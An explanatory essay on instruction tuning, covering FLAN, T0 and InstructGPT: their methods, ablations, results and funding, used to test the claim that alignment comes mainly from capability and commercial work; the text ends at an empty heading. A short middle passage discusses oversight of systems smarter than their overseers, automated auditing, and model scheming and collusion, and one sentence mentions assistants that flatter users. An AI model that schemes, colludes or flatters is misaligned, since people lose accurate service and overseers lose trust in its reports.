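# Instruction tuning and what it shows about where alignment progress comes from

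## What instruction tuning is, and the claim built on it

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many different tasks, each written as a request with its answer, so that the model can answer requests that were not in its training data. The method developed around 2021, largely in ordinary research on language tasks such as translation, summarizing and question answering. Developers now use it, along with other training, to build the assistants they release to the public.

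That history has become part of an argument about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Instruction tuning made models better behaved, and many of the people who worked on it were trying to make models better at tasks. So, the argument goes, alignment may be mostly a by-product of building capable systems that people want to use. This argument generalizes quickly from one method to a whole field, and it uses "alignment" in two different senses.

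### From continuing text to answering a request

An assistant starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, most of it from the internet. This first stage of training is called pretraining. A base model can write fluently on almost anything, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a further-trained version of its base model GPT-3. The post compares the two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone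 could see them.

GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation, because a line like that prompt could easily appear in a list of similar lines, such as a page of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random web page. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues call the next-token objective used in pretraining "misaligned" because predicting text on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions.

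GPT-3 may still have had the knowledge to answer. OpenAI described its further training as unlocking abilities that the base model already had but that users could reach only by writing careful prompts. The company's reason was that this training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining.

### The training loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Write the prompt as $x$ and the answer as a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss for one example is

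$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss for one example is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the given answer, when it has the prompt and the earlier answer tokens as input. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.21. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all the examples.

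Pretraining uses the same formula on different text, and it scores every token of a document, whereas SFT in this form scores only the answer and treats the prompt as given. The formula has no term for truth, kindness or safety. If the examples include polite refusals of dangerous requests, lowering the loss makes such refusals more likely. Otherwise, the loss doesn't train the model to refuse, though the model may pick up some caution from elsewhere.

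Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on many tasks, each phrased as a natural-language request. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably, including Zhang, Dong and colleagues in their 2023 survey, *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, but SFT can also train a model on a single task, which produces a specialist. The survey describes each training item as an instruction, an optional input and the expected output. Developers commonly get these items by having an existing language model write the outputs or by passing an old dataset through templates, which are sentence patterns that turn each row into a request and its answer. For example, a row that pairs the sentence "He likes the cat" with the label "positive" becomes a question about whether the sentence is positive or negative, with "positive" as the answer.

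Researchers hope that a model trained on enough such tasks will learn something more general than the tasks themselves. They test this by leaving some kinds of task out of training. Ouyang and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found that instruction tuning improves performance on these held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite critics who are less convinced. Some suspect that models improve only on tasks that are heavily represented in the training data, others that models learn surface patterns such as the format of an answer. This matters for alignment too, since a model could learn to sound like a careful assistant without becoming much more careful.

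SFT gives the model answers to imitate but no direct information about worse ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. People compare several answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Post-training is all the training, including SFT and RLHF, that turns a base model into a released assistant.

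### Helpful, honest, harmless

Developers needed some account of what a good answer is. The usual one comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. In brief:

- Helpful: the assistant does the task or answers the question, and asks for details it needs.
- Honest: it gives accurate information, conveys how sure it is, and does not mislead people, including about itself.
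- Harmless: it avoids offensive or discriminatory conduct and declines to help with dangerous acts.

The standards can conflict, most plainly when a user asks for help harming someone else. Askell and colleagues chose them partly because they are simple and memorable, and acknowledge that they leave questions open, including whose interests an assistant should serve and how to combine the interests of several people. They also considered a fourth standard, "handleable", meaning that the assistant responds to human feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. They warned that they had not chosen the standards with security in mind, and that a system that is not fully aligned may need other safeguards.

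### Two meanings of alignment

"Aligned" can mean that an assistant behaves well in everyday use, such as by answering the question, admitting ignorance and refusing to help build a bomb. It can also mean that a system reliably does what people intend, even where they cannot check the result. A user can check a summary of a two-page letter by reading the letter, but if a company has an AI system run a long research project, there may be nobody who can tell whether the system did it faithfully.

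The training methods above depend on this kind of checking. SFT needs someone who can write or recognize a good answer, and RLHF needs someone who can tell which of two answers is better. This dependence is central to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and expects developers to manage faults they can easily detect. But he worries about oversight of systems smarter than their overseers, where no one can establish the ground truth that training requires. He also distinguishes behaving well from behaving well for the right reasons, because only the right reasons would give people grounds to trust a system where they cannot check it.

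Leike, by then at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), but he draws the boundary in the same place. His evidence for progress is automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better on this measure than those from May. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he is judging his own company's models. He also describes the work as still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce.

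People disagree about how long that will stay true. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak thinks that developers have arguably already passed the point where human supervision is reliable at the scale required, and that alignment has kept improving anyway because models can monitor other models. If he is right, the move from checkable to uncheckable work may be less abrupt than Hubinger fears. But Barak's optimism depends on current models not showing much scheming or collusion, and he does not think alignment is improving fast enough for the rising stakes. An OpenAI essay from September 2026 still described the search for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring as ongoing.

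The forum writer plex gives the two senses separate names in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), and argues that companies work on the product kind because it makes money right away, gives quick experimental feedback and suits the staff they already have. One commenter asked for evidence that today's methods would fail on more capable models, and plex conceded that the post had not explained this method by method. The distinction can stand without that evidence, because it implies only that success in everyday use leaves open whether the methods would work on superintelligence.

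### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument from instruction tuning contains three separate claims.

The origin claim is that instruction following came from ordinary language research, not alignment research. People dispute this history. The essay *Is AI alignment on track?* (2023) credits researchers worried about existential risk with RLHF, and RLHF with making base models usable by the general public. OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to its product, but it also listed FLAN and T0 as related work. Both projects fine-tuned models to follow instructions using academic language datasets.

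The contribution claim is that this language research produced much of the helpful and harmless behavior of deployed assistants. "Much" leaves room for other sources. For example, instruction tuning could account for much of an assistant's readiness to help, while RLHF, or examples people wrote specifically for safety, accounts for most of its refusals.

The incentive claim is far broader: alignment progress in general comes mainly from capability work and commercial incentives.

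The incentive claim could be false even if the origin and contribution claims are both true. One reason is that instruction tuning is a favourable example, so it can't show how often better behaviour and usefulness coincide. Following instructions makes a model both better behaved and more useful, so anyone interested in usefulness had a reason to work on it.

The word "alignment" also changes meaning between the claims. In the contribution claim, it refers to everyday conduct, which customers can see and reward. The incentive claim also includes conduct that nobody can check, and a customer cannot easily prefer the more faithful of two systems when both outputs look equally good. Other commercial pressure may come from lawsuits or from business clients who demand testing, but it could not rely on users noticing the difference.

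Alignment researchers could also have invented every important method while a company paid them because the results sold. The origin claim would then be false, but the incentive claim would gain some support.

The overlap between alignment work and product work can support opposite conclusions. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) observes that RLHF is almost perfectly suited to building better products, and treats this as grounds for suspicion, because methods that produce a chatbot people will pay for may do little to prevent severe harm. An optimist can conclude from the same observation that the market is funding safety.

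### Academic interest, usefulness and profit

"Capability work and commercial incentives" also combines motives that should be kept separate. An academic researcher may want to know whether a model can generalize to tasks it has not seen, and a better score on held-out tasks is success even if no one ever uses the model. Someone building for users wants answers that those users find good. A company that wants profit needs revenue to exceed costs. "Usefulness-driven work" covers the first two, whoever funds them. Its aim and its measure of success are better performance on tasks or for users.

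People confuse these motives because they often agree, but they don't always. A model can excel at labelling film reviews and be of little use to someone drafting a letter. An assistant that flatters its users may keep them subscribed and serve them badly. A free public model can be useful and earn nothing. The profit motive can also lead developers to reject methods that alignment researchers have already developed. OpenAI worried in 2022 about the "alignment tax", the performance or money a developer gives up to make a model better aligned, because developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes a model worse at tasks people care about. Within a company, staff may care about safety while revenue shapes which of their projects reach the product. The Gradient makes a similar distinction between an organization's objectives and those of the people in it.

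We can learn little about where a model's good behaviour came from just by knowing that it behaves well. For each case, we need to ask who built the model, which bears on the origin claim, and who paid for it, because a university grant and a product budget are evidence for different things. We also need to ask what the builders counted as success. A team that measured only accuracy on held-out tasks may have improved the model's conduct without aiming to, whereas a team that measured harmful answers was aiming to improve it. Finally, we need to ask what conduct changed, preferably by comparison with the same base model without the extra training, and what was still missing, since a model that follows every request won't refuse dangerous ones.

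## FLAN: existing language datasets rewritten as instructions

Google researchers built FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) in 2021 by fine-tuning a large base model on 62 existing language datasets, which they had rewritten as instructions. Other groups had already tried to get one model to do many tasks, and some had begun describing those tasks to the model in plain English. Their papers are relevant to the origin claim because they record who was working on instruction following, who paid for it, and what problem the researchers thought they were solving.

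### The work FLAN built on

Researchers in natural language processing long built a separate model for each task. A model trained only on pairs of English and German sentences needs no instruction, because translating is all it does. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) at Salesforce Research tried to get one model to do ten tasks. They rewrote every example in ten datasets as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is the English sentence, and the answer is the German one.

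They then trained a single network on all ten tasks, using the same kind of loss as SFT. Each task has a score from 0 to 100, and the best joint model's scores add up to 572, against 586 for ten separately trained copies of the network. Joint training therefore lowered the total only slightly, but its effects varied by task. The translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7, while the score for extracting kinds of fact absent from training rose from 15.6 to 34.7. The joint model also got 62% on a dataset it had never trained on for entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The task itself wasn't new to the model, because it had trained on a different entailment dataset.

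In 2020 GPT-3 showed that a large language model could often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) examined whether a model could do the same from a written description of the task. The name comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, including writing examples for language datasets. Efrat and Levy adapted guidelines these workers had followed and gave them to GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 but had not received it.

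GPT-2 did very badly. When instructed to write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, it produced an acceptable set 0.2% of the time. When asked for a particular word of a sentence, such as the fourth, it was right 2% of the time, which is worse than always answering "the" (6.4%). Even these scores were generous, because an output counted as correct if its opening part was correct, whatever came after.

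The errors resemble GPT-3's response to the moon-landing prompt. One task gave GPT-2 the highlights of a news story and asked for questions about them. In 24% of sampled outputs, GPT-2 wrote more highlights instead. The instructions also ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one. Efrat and Levy left open whether a larger model, or one trained on instructions, would do better.

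Two groups tried training in April 2021. One was Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) at the University of California, Berkeley, who reported their work in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*. They collected 43 datasets for sorting texts into categories and wrote 441 descriptions of the category labels, each as a yes/no question such as "Does the tweet contain irony?" They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on these questions and tested it on datasets unlike those in its training. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, so guessing scores 50%. The tuned model scored 3.3 points higher on average than a question-answering model of the same size.

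Removing pretraining had a much larger effect. A network with random initial parameters did no better than guessing after the same fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the model already "knows" how to do the tasks after pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge. OpenAI explained InstructGPT in much the same way the following year. Zhong and colleagues also called next-word prediction "misaligned" with answering prompts, the word that Ouyang and colleagues later used. In the Berkeley paper, it refers to a mismatch between the training objective and the model's use, which lowers accuracy. So work on text classification had already made part of the diagnosis now associated with alignment research.

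Some of the 43 datasets had moral content, such as hate speech detection and short scenarios in which the model judges whether an excuse is reasonable. These train a model to label conduct, which is different from training it to behave well. The researchers warned against using their system for hate speech detection because they didn't know how reliable or fair it was. They also predicted that companies selling access to language models would have a reason to collect customers' prompts and train on them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

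The other project, Natural Instructions, used guidelines written for crowdworkers as training material. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, obtained the guidelines for nine datasets from the datasets' creators and divided them into 61 small tasks. Each task came with a definition, things to avoid, and examples of good and bad answers. They fine-tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, scoring its outputs from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. Separate copies of BART, each trained directly on one test task, averaged 66. Training on more tasks helped only the models that received instructions.

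GPT-3 scored 24 on the same test, below BART, a model more than a thousand times smaller. But when Mishra and colleagues left the examples of bad answers out of the instructions, the order reversed, with GPT-3 rising to 44 and BART to 35. The GPT-3 version they used was called "davinci-instruct", which suggests that OpenAI had already adapted it to follow instructions. If so, OpenAI's work overlapped with the academic work, and publication dates don't reliably show who had the idea first.

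These four projects had quite different sources of funding. Salesforce employed McCann and his co-authors. Efrat and Levy thanked the Blavatnik Fund, the Alon Scholarship and a data science centre at Tel Aviv University, and Levy also worked at Facebook's AI laboratory. Zhong and colleagues named no funder. Mishra and colleagues thanked two programmes of DARPA (the US military's advanced research agency), the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and the Paul G. Allen Foundation. This is decent evidence that instruction following grew out of capability research. It is weaker evidence that commercial incentives drove the work, since defence agencies, a science agency and a charitable foundation, none of which was selling an assistant, paid for a good part of it.

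### From a dataset row to a request

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN. Making a large set of tasks from scratch would have taken a lot of resources, so FLAN's builders reused 62 existing public datasets. They sorted these into twelve clusters by type of task, including translation, summarization, entailment, reading comprehension, judging whether a review is positive, and answering factual questions from memory.

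The team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Most describe the original task in different words. Up to three reverse the task, so a dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative also produces requests to write a review. The team formatted each training example with one of its dataset's templates, picked at random.

One row comes from CommitmentBank, a small entailment dataset. It becomes a training example like this:

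- The row has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The premise is a transcribed conversation in which a woman talks about riding an exercise bike and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it." The label marks the hypothesis as false given the premise.
- The template puts the conversation first and then asks: "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?"
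- After the question comes a list of the permitted answers: "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say".
- The target, the text that the model should produce, is "No".

As in any SFT, training on this example makes the target answer more likely.

The list of permitted answers, which Wei and colleagues call the options suffix, fixes a problem with how earlier researchers tested models on yes/no questions. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and took the higher one. This can go wrong because a model may split its probability among several ways of saying yes. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "correct" 0.2, "true" 0.1 and "no" 0.35. The affirmative answers total 0.6, but the comparison returns "no". With the options in the prompt, the model can learn to put its probability on the listed wording.

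A FLAN prompt reads much like a request to a person, whereas prompts for GPT-3 imitated text that might appear in pretraining data, such as an exam with an answer key. Base models handle FLAN's wording badly. When the team asked the untuned model to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". On most tasks that require writing, it scored close to zero with such prompts. The team therefore tested the base model with GPT-3's prompts to make the comparison fairer.

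### Keeping whole kinds of task out of training

Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its cluster, because a model that trains on one entailment dataset and then does well on another may simply have learned entailment. They trained a separate version of FLAN to test each cluster, such as entailment or translation. For the entailment test, they trained on the other clusters but also left out the paraphrase datasets, because two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other.

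FLAN is therefore several models trained by the same method. The team could use the row about the exercise bike to train the version they tested on translation, but not the version they tested on entailment. They acknowledged that deciding which datasets belonged together took some judgement. Still, this test is much harder than the one McCann's group had set with its second entailment dataset.

### Mixing large and small datasets

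The datasets differ greatly in size. CommitmentBank has 250 training rows, while other datasets have hundreds of thousands. If training drew rows at random from one big pool, a few large datasets would supply nearly everything. Wei and colleagues first limited each dataset to 30,000 training examples. They then sampled datasets in proportion to size, but stopped counting at 3,000. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples after the first limit, the probability that the next example comes from it is

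$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\ 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\ 3000)}.$$

For example, three datasets with 25,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples are all below the limit of 30,000, so only the cap of 3,000 affects their weights. The weights are 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000, which add up to 7,000.

| Examples in dataset | Weight | Share of training with the cap | Share without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3,000 | 42.9% | 86.2% |
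| 3,000 | 3,000 | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.3% | 3.4% |

The largest dataset now supplies the same share as one with 3,000 examples, so training draws each row of the largest dataset only about an eighth as often as a row from either of the others. The rule trades some depth on the big tasks for variety, which makes sense if the aim is to teach the model to follow instructions in general.

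The base model was LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Unlike LaMDA, Google's conversational model, LaMDA-PT had no further training for dialogue. So if FLAN follows instructions better than LaMDA-PT, the cause is the instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total. This was roughly one ten-thousandth of the pretraining data, and it took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips. Fine-tuning took little computing power for people who already had the base model, but almost nobody outside a few companies had one of that size. The LaMDA researcher Daniel De Freitas helped start the project and gave the team access to some of the computing power. Company money paid for the base model, and the wider research community supplied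 the datasets.

### Results on unseen kinds of task

The paper's best-known result is that FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. But for each dataset, the count uses the FLAN template that scored best on a separate development set. GPT-3 was also a different model with different pretraining, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning alone.

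Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT isolates that effect better. The table below gives scores for four tasks, with FLAN's scores averaged over its templates. The second column gives LaMDA-PT's scores when its prompt included a few solved examples of the task.

| Task and measure | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2, accuracy) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
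| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Writing a sentence from given concepts (CommonGen, word overlap) | 3.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 |
| Difficult entailment questions (ANLI, first round, accuracy) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three tasks, FLAN's gain over the base model is very large when the base model gets no examples and almost zero when it gets three to five. LaMDA-PT could already translate French and recognize a negative review, but a plain request wasn't enough to make it do so. These results fit the view that instruction tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to access. The entailment result fits less well, because instruction tuning helped LaMDA-PT on that task and solved examples didn't.

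FLAN still scored well below models trained specifically for a task. On RTE, another entailment dataset, it averaged 78.3%, compared with 92.5% for a specialist model. Its accuracy could also depend heavily on how the instructions were worded. On CommitmentBank it averaged 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points across templates for the same task, although the test set has only 56 examples. Adding solved examples alongside the instructions raised scores in every task cluster tested and reduced the differences between templates.

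Another worry is that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining. Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining text for overlaps and found many, though in the datasets with the most overlap, the matches were mostly in background passages. Removing the overlapping examples did not generally lower FLAN's scores, but Wei and colleagues cautioned that such searches are imprecise.

Instruction tuning mostly did not help on tasks that already amount to continuing text. Some commonsense tests give the start of a sentence or short passage and ask which ending is most plausible, and others ask what a pronoun refers to by having the model complete a sentence. This is very close to what a base model does in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tasks. Most of the losses were small, such as 56.4% against 57.0% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing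 endings. But instruction tuning can evidently make a model worse at some of what it did before. On ReCoRD, a reading test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence about a news story, FLAN averaged 67.8% against 87.6% for LaMDA-PT with one solved example.

FLAN did well across dozens of benchmarks but still misread what people wanted, even in some requests that a child could manage. It gave the wrong answer when asked for the second word of a sentence, the same kind of task GPT-2 had failed in the Turking Test. When asked to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question into Danish.

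### Varying the clusters, the size and the instructions

The paper also reports three ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to see how much it contributes.

To test the effect of adding clusters, the team held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, and trained models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. The team added the clusters in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show which ones helped most. In a further test, using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%, but using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference. The researchers found this striking because they had written ten templates to stop the model from fixating on particular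 phrasings. These results gave later developers a reason to collect more tasks, as Google did in its larger Flan collection.

The effect of instruction tuning depended on model size. The team repeated the experiment at 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning clearly improved the two largest models on held-out tasks but made the three smaller models worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions.

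The 8 billion figure is not a general threshold. Mishra's group had reported gains from instructions with a model of 140 million parameters, although they compared models fine-tuned with and without instructions, rather than a tuned model with an untuned one. T0, a public research project with a model of 11 billion parameters, also improved on unseen tasks. These models had a different architecture from FLAN's. The ablation does show that a team using Google's recipe on a small version of Google's model would have concluded that instruction tuning was harmful, so this particular discovery depended partly on access to very large models.

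The remaining ablation tests whether the instructions matter. Unlike its base model, FLAN was fine-tuned on many tasks, and those tasks were phrased as instructions. Multitask fine-tuning alone might have produced the whole gain. The team therefore trained one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and another on inputs preceded only by the name of the task and dataset. The scores below are averages over four held-out clusters.

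| Prompts in training | Prompts in testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |

The gap of 18 points between the first two rows probably overstates the value of instructions. The model trained on bare inputs was given no instructions until the test, so both the format and the task were unfamiliar. The last row is a fairer comparison because the format stays the same, and the gap there is about 8 points. On entailment, the model with dataset names scored higher than FLAN, by 60.2 to 56.2, which Wei and colleagues attribute largely to one high score on CommitmentBank's 56 test examples. FLAN was well ahead on the other three clusters, so natural-language instructions do seem to add something beyond multitask training.

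### The stated aim, and what the paper has on harm

Wei and colleagues wanted large models to perform better without worked examples, which they said would "expand their reach to a broader audience." In an appendix, they hoped that training models to respond to instructions would make them "more accessible to non-technical users." They measured success by accuracy, or a similar score, on held-out tasks. The work was driven purely by usefulness. The paper gives no sign that the team saw itself as working on alignment, and it announces no product. They noted that a model of FLAN's size was costly to serve. They released the code for loading their training data, and OpenAI later compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN data.

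FLAN's training bears most directly on helpfulness, one of the three standards for an assistant. The model learned to do the task it was given instead of continuing the text, and to keep to the permitted answers. This was a real change in behavior, and the people who produced it were trying to raise benchmark scores.

The paper offers little evidence about FLAN's honesty. FLAN answered more factual questions correctly than its base model, but the paper doesn't test whether it admits ignorance. FLAN averaged 79.5 on the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, and 40.9 on the second, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. This drop could mean that FLAN tries to answer every question, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable ones. The team also had trouble determining where answers ended on the second version, so scoring may explain some of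 the drop.

The FLAN paper reports no test of harmlessness, whether for toxic language, social bias or responses to dangerous requests. None of the twelve task clusters consists of requests that the model should refuse, so it had no refusals to imitate in training.

The FLAN paper briefly discusses harm in an ethics statement near the end. It warns that labelled datasets can contain undesirable biases, which a model may carry into new tasks. It also notes that instruction-tuned models may take less data and expertise to use, and that easier access could increase both the benefits and the risks. The added risk follows from FLAN's success, because a model that anyone can direct in plain English is also easier to misuse. The paper proposes no remedy for misuse. It does suggest, as future work, using fine-tuning to improve models' behaviour on bias and fairness, and it cites Solaiman and Dennison,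 who had already done this with a purpose-built dataset.

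## T0: a public research project tests the same idea

Around the time Google built FLAN, volunteers in BigScience, a public research collaboration, tried nearly the same method on a much smaller model that anyone could download. They named the result T0 and released the model, its training data and their tools.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tested whether developers could directly train a model to do tasks zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone, without worked examples. GPT-3 could already do some tasks this way, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. A popular explanation was that web text teaches tasks by accident. For example, some websites are just lists of trivia questions and answers, much like a training set for question answering. If that explanation is right, training on tasks deliberately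 might produce the same ability in a smaller model. The team also wanted to know whether training on many wordings of each task would make a model less sensitive to how people phrase their requests.

### Who built T0, and with what

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, and the people who ran Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the founders were worried that companies trained most large models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or the people the models could hurt. Their application for time on Jean Zay named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the goal was to publicly release a large language model, which BigScience did in July 2022. T0 came earlier, from the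 working group on prompts, one of about thirty in the project.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues traced direct contributions from 365 of them. The project never became a legal entity and could not pay contributors, who joined because they believed in its aims or hoped for benefits such as co-authorship, training or a job. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes a mix of people from academia, civil society and industry, coordinated by Hugging Face. The company also supplied two project managers and extra resources when deadlines approached. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, are unsure the project would have succeeded without this help.

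Jean Zay processed T0's data and ran the evaluations, but all training ran on Google's chips, using credits Google had donated to Hugging Face. One training run of the main model took about 27 hours. The base model was a version of T5, which Google had already released publicly. A French research agency paid for part of the work.

T0 is good evidence for the origin claim. BigScience's ethical aims mostly concerned who gets to build and examine language models, and the T0 team measured success by accuracy on held-out tasks. T0 is weaker evidence for the incentive claim. Two companies provided essential help, and Hugging Face may have expected to gain from hosting more open models, but the project gave its results away and most of the labour was unpaid.

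### Two thousand templates

The team put out an open call for templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions in 8 countries contributed. They used a web tool, which *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. A contributor browsed a dataset, wrote a pattern for the request and another for the answer, and immediately saw both filled in with data from real rows. Another contributor reviewed the template before it entered the shared collection.

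The guidelines required each template to state the task clearly enough for an adult with no specialist knowledge to understand. They also encouraged contributors to write at least five to ten templates per dataset and to vary the wording. As in FLAN, some templates reverse the original task, for example by asking for a question that fits a given answer. The collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when the T0 paper appeared.

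### One model, four kinds of task held out

For T0, the team sorted 62 of these datasets into 12 tasks. They kept four tasks out of training: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the best continuation of a text, and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They chose entailment partly because most people can do it without having practised it. Unlike FLAN, T0 is a single model, which was tested on all four unfamiliar tasks.

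The two teams disagreed about what counts as an unfamiliar task. Unlike FLAN's builders, the T0 team kept paraphrase datasets in training before testing entailment. A team member had looked through two entailment datasets and found almost no examples that were also paraphrases, and earlier research had found that training on paraphrases first could make a model worse at entailment.

The main model has 11 billion parameters. Google had pretrained T5 to fill in missing pieces of text, then trained it further on next-token prediction so it could write continuous text. The T0 team fine-tuned this version with the usual SFT loss.

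The T0 team used a stricter reporting method than the one behind FLAN's best-known count, which relied on the best template. Picking the best template requires labelled examples of a task the model is supposed to be seeing for the first time, so the T0 team tested every template and reported the median score. They also chose which saved version of the model to use by its scores on the training tasks alone.

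### Results, and the effect of more templates

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. The comparison probably favours GPT-3, because OpenAI had published results from only one prompt per dataset. The T0 team ran GPT-3 on RTE, an entailment dataset, with ten prompt templates. The template OpenAI had used scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing. T0's median on RTE was 81.2%.

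Comparing T0 with the untuned T5 better isolates the effect of the training. The team also trained versions of T0 with fewer templates. The median accuracies are below.

| Held-out dataset | Untuned T5 | One template per dataset | 5.7 on average | 8.0 on average (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Entailment (CommitmentBank) | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
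| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 |

Training with one template per dataset produced most of the gain on RTE and StoryCloze. Increasing the average to 5.7 templates per dataset raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between test templates on 7. In the earlier FLAN experiments, by contrast, extra templates made hardly any difference.

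T0 lost to GPT-3 on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Wei and colleagues had found instructions of little use on tasks like HellaSwag, so the T0 team tried removing them, and the median score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

Adding datasets had less regular effects. The team trained T0 on 39 datasets, T0+ on 49 and T0++ on 55. T0++ had a higher median than T0 on all five datasets that no version was trained on. The paper's full results include a drop on RTE from 81.2% for T0 to 65.0% for T0+, although its text describes a steady rise.

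The team also tested the models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult and unusual tests contributed by many researchers. On 13 of them, at least one of the three T0 versions beat all the ordinary language models that Google had trained as baselines. T0 itself scored higher than untuned T5 on all 14, though sometimes only just. Its training did little to help it tell true statements from common misconceptions, where its score rose from 51.6% to 52.5%.

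### Why T0 gained at a size where FLAN lost

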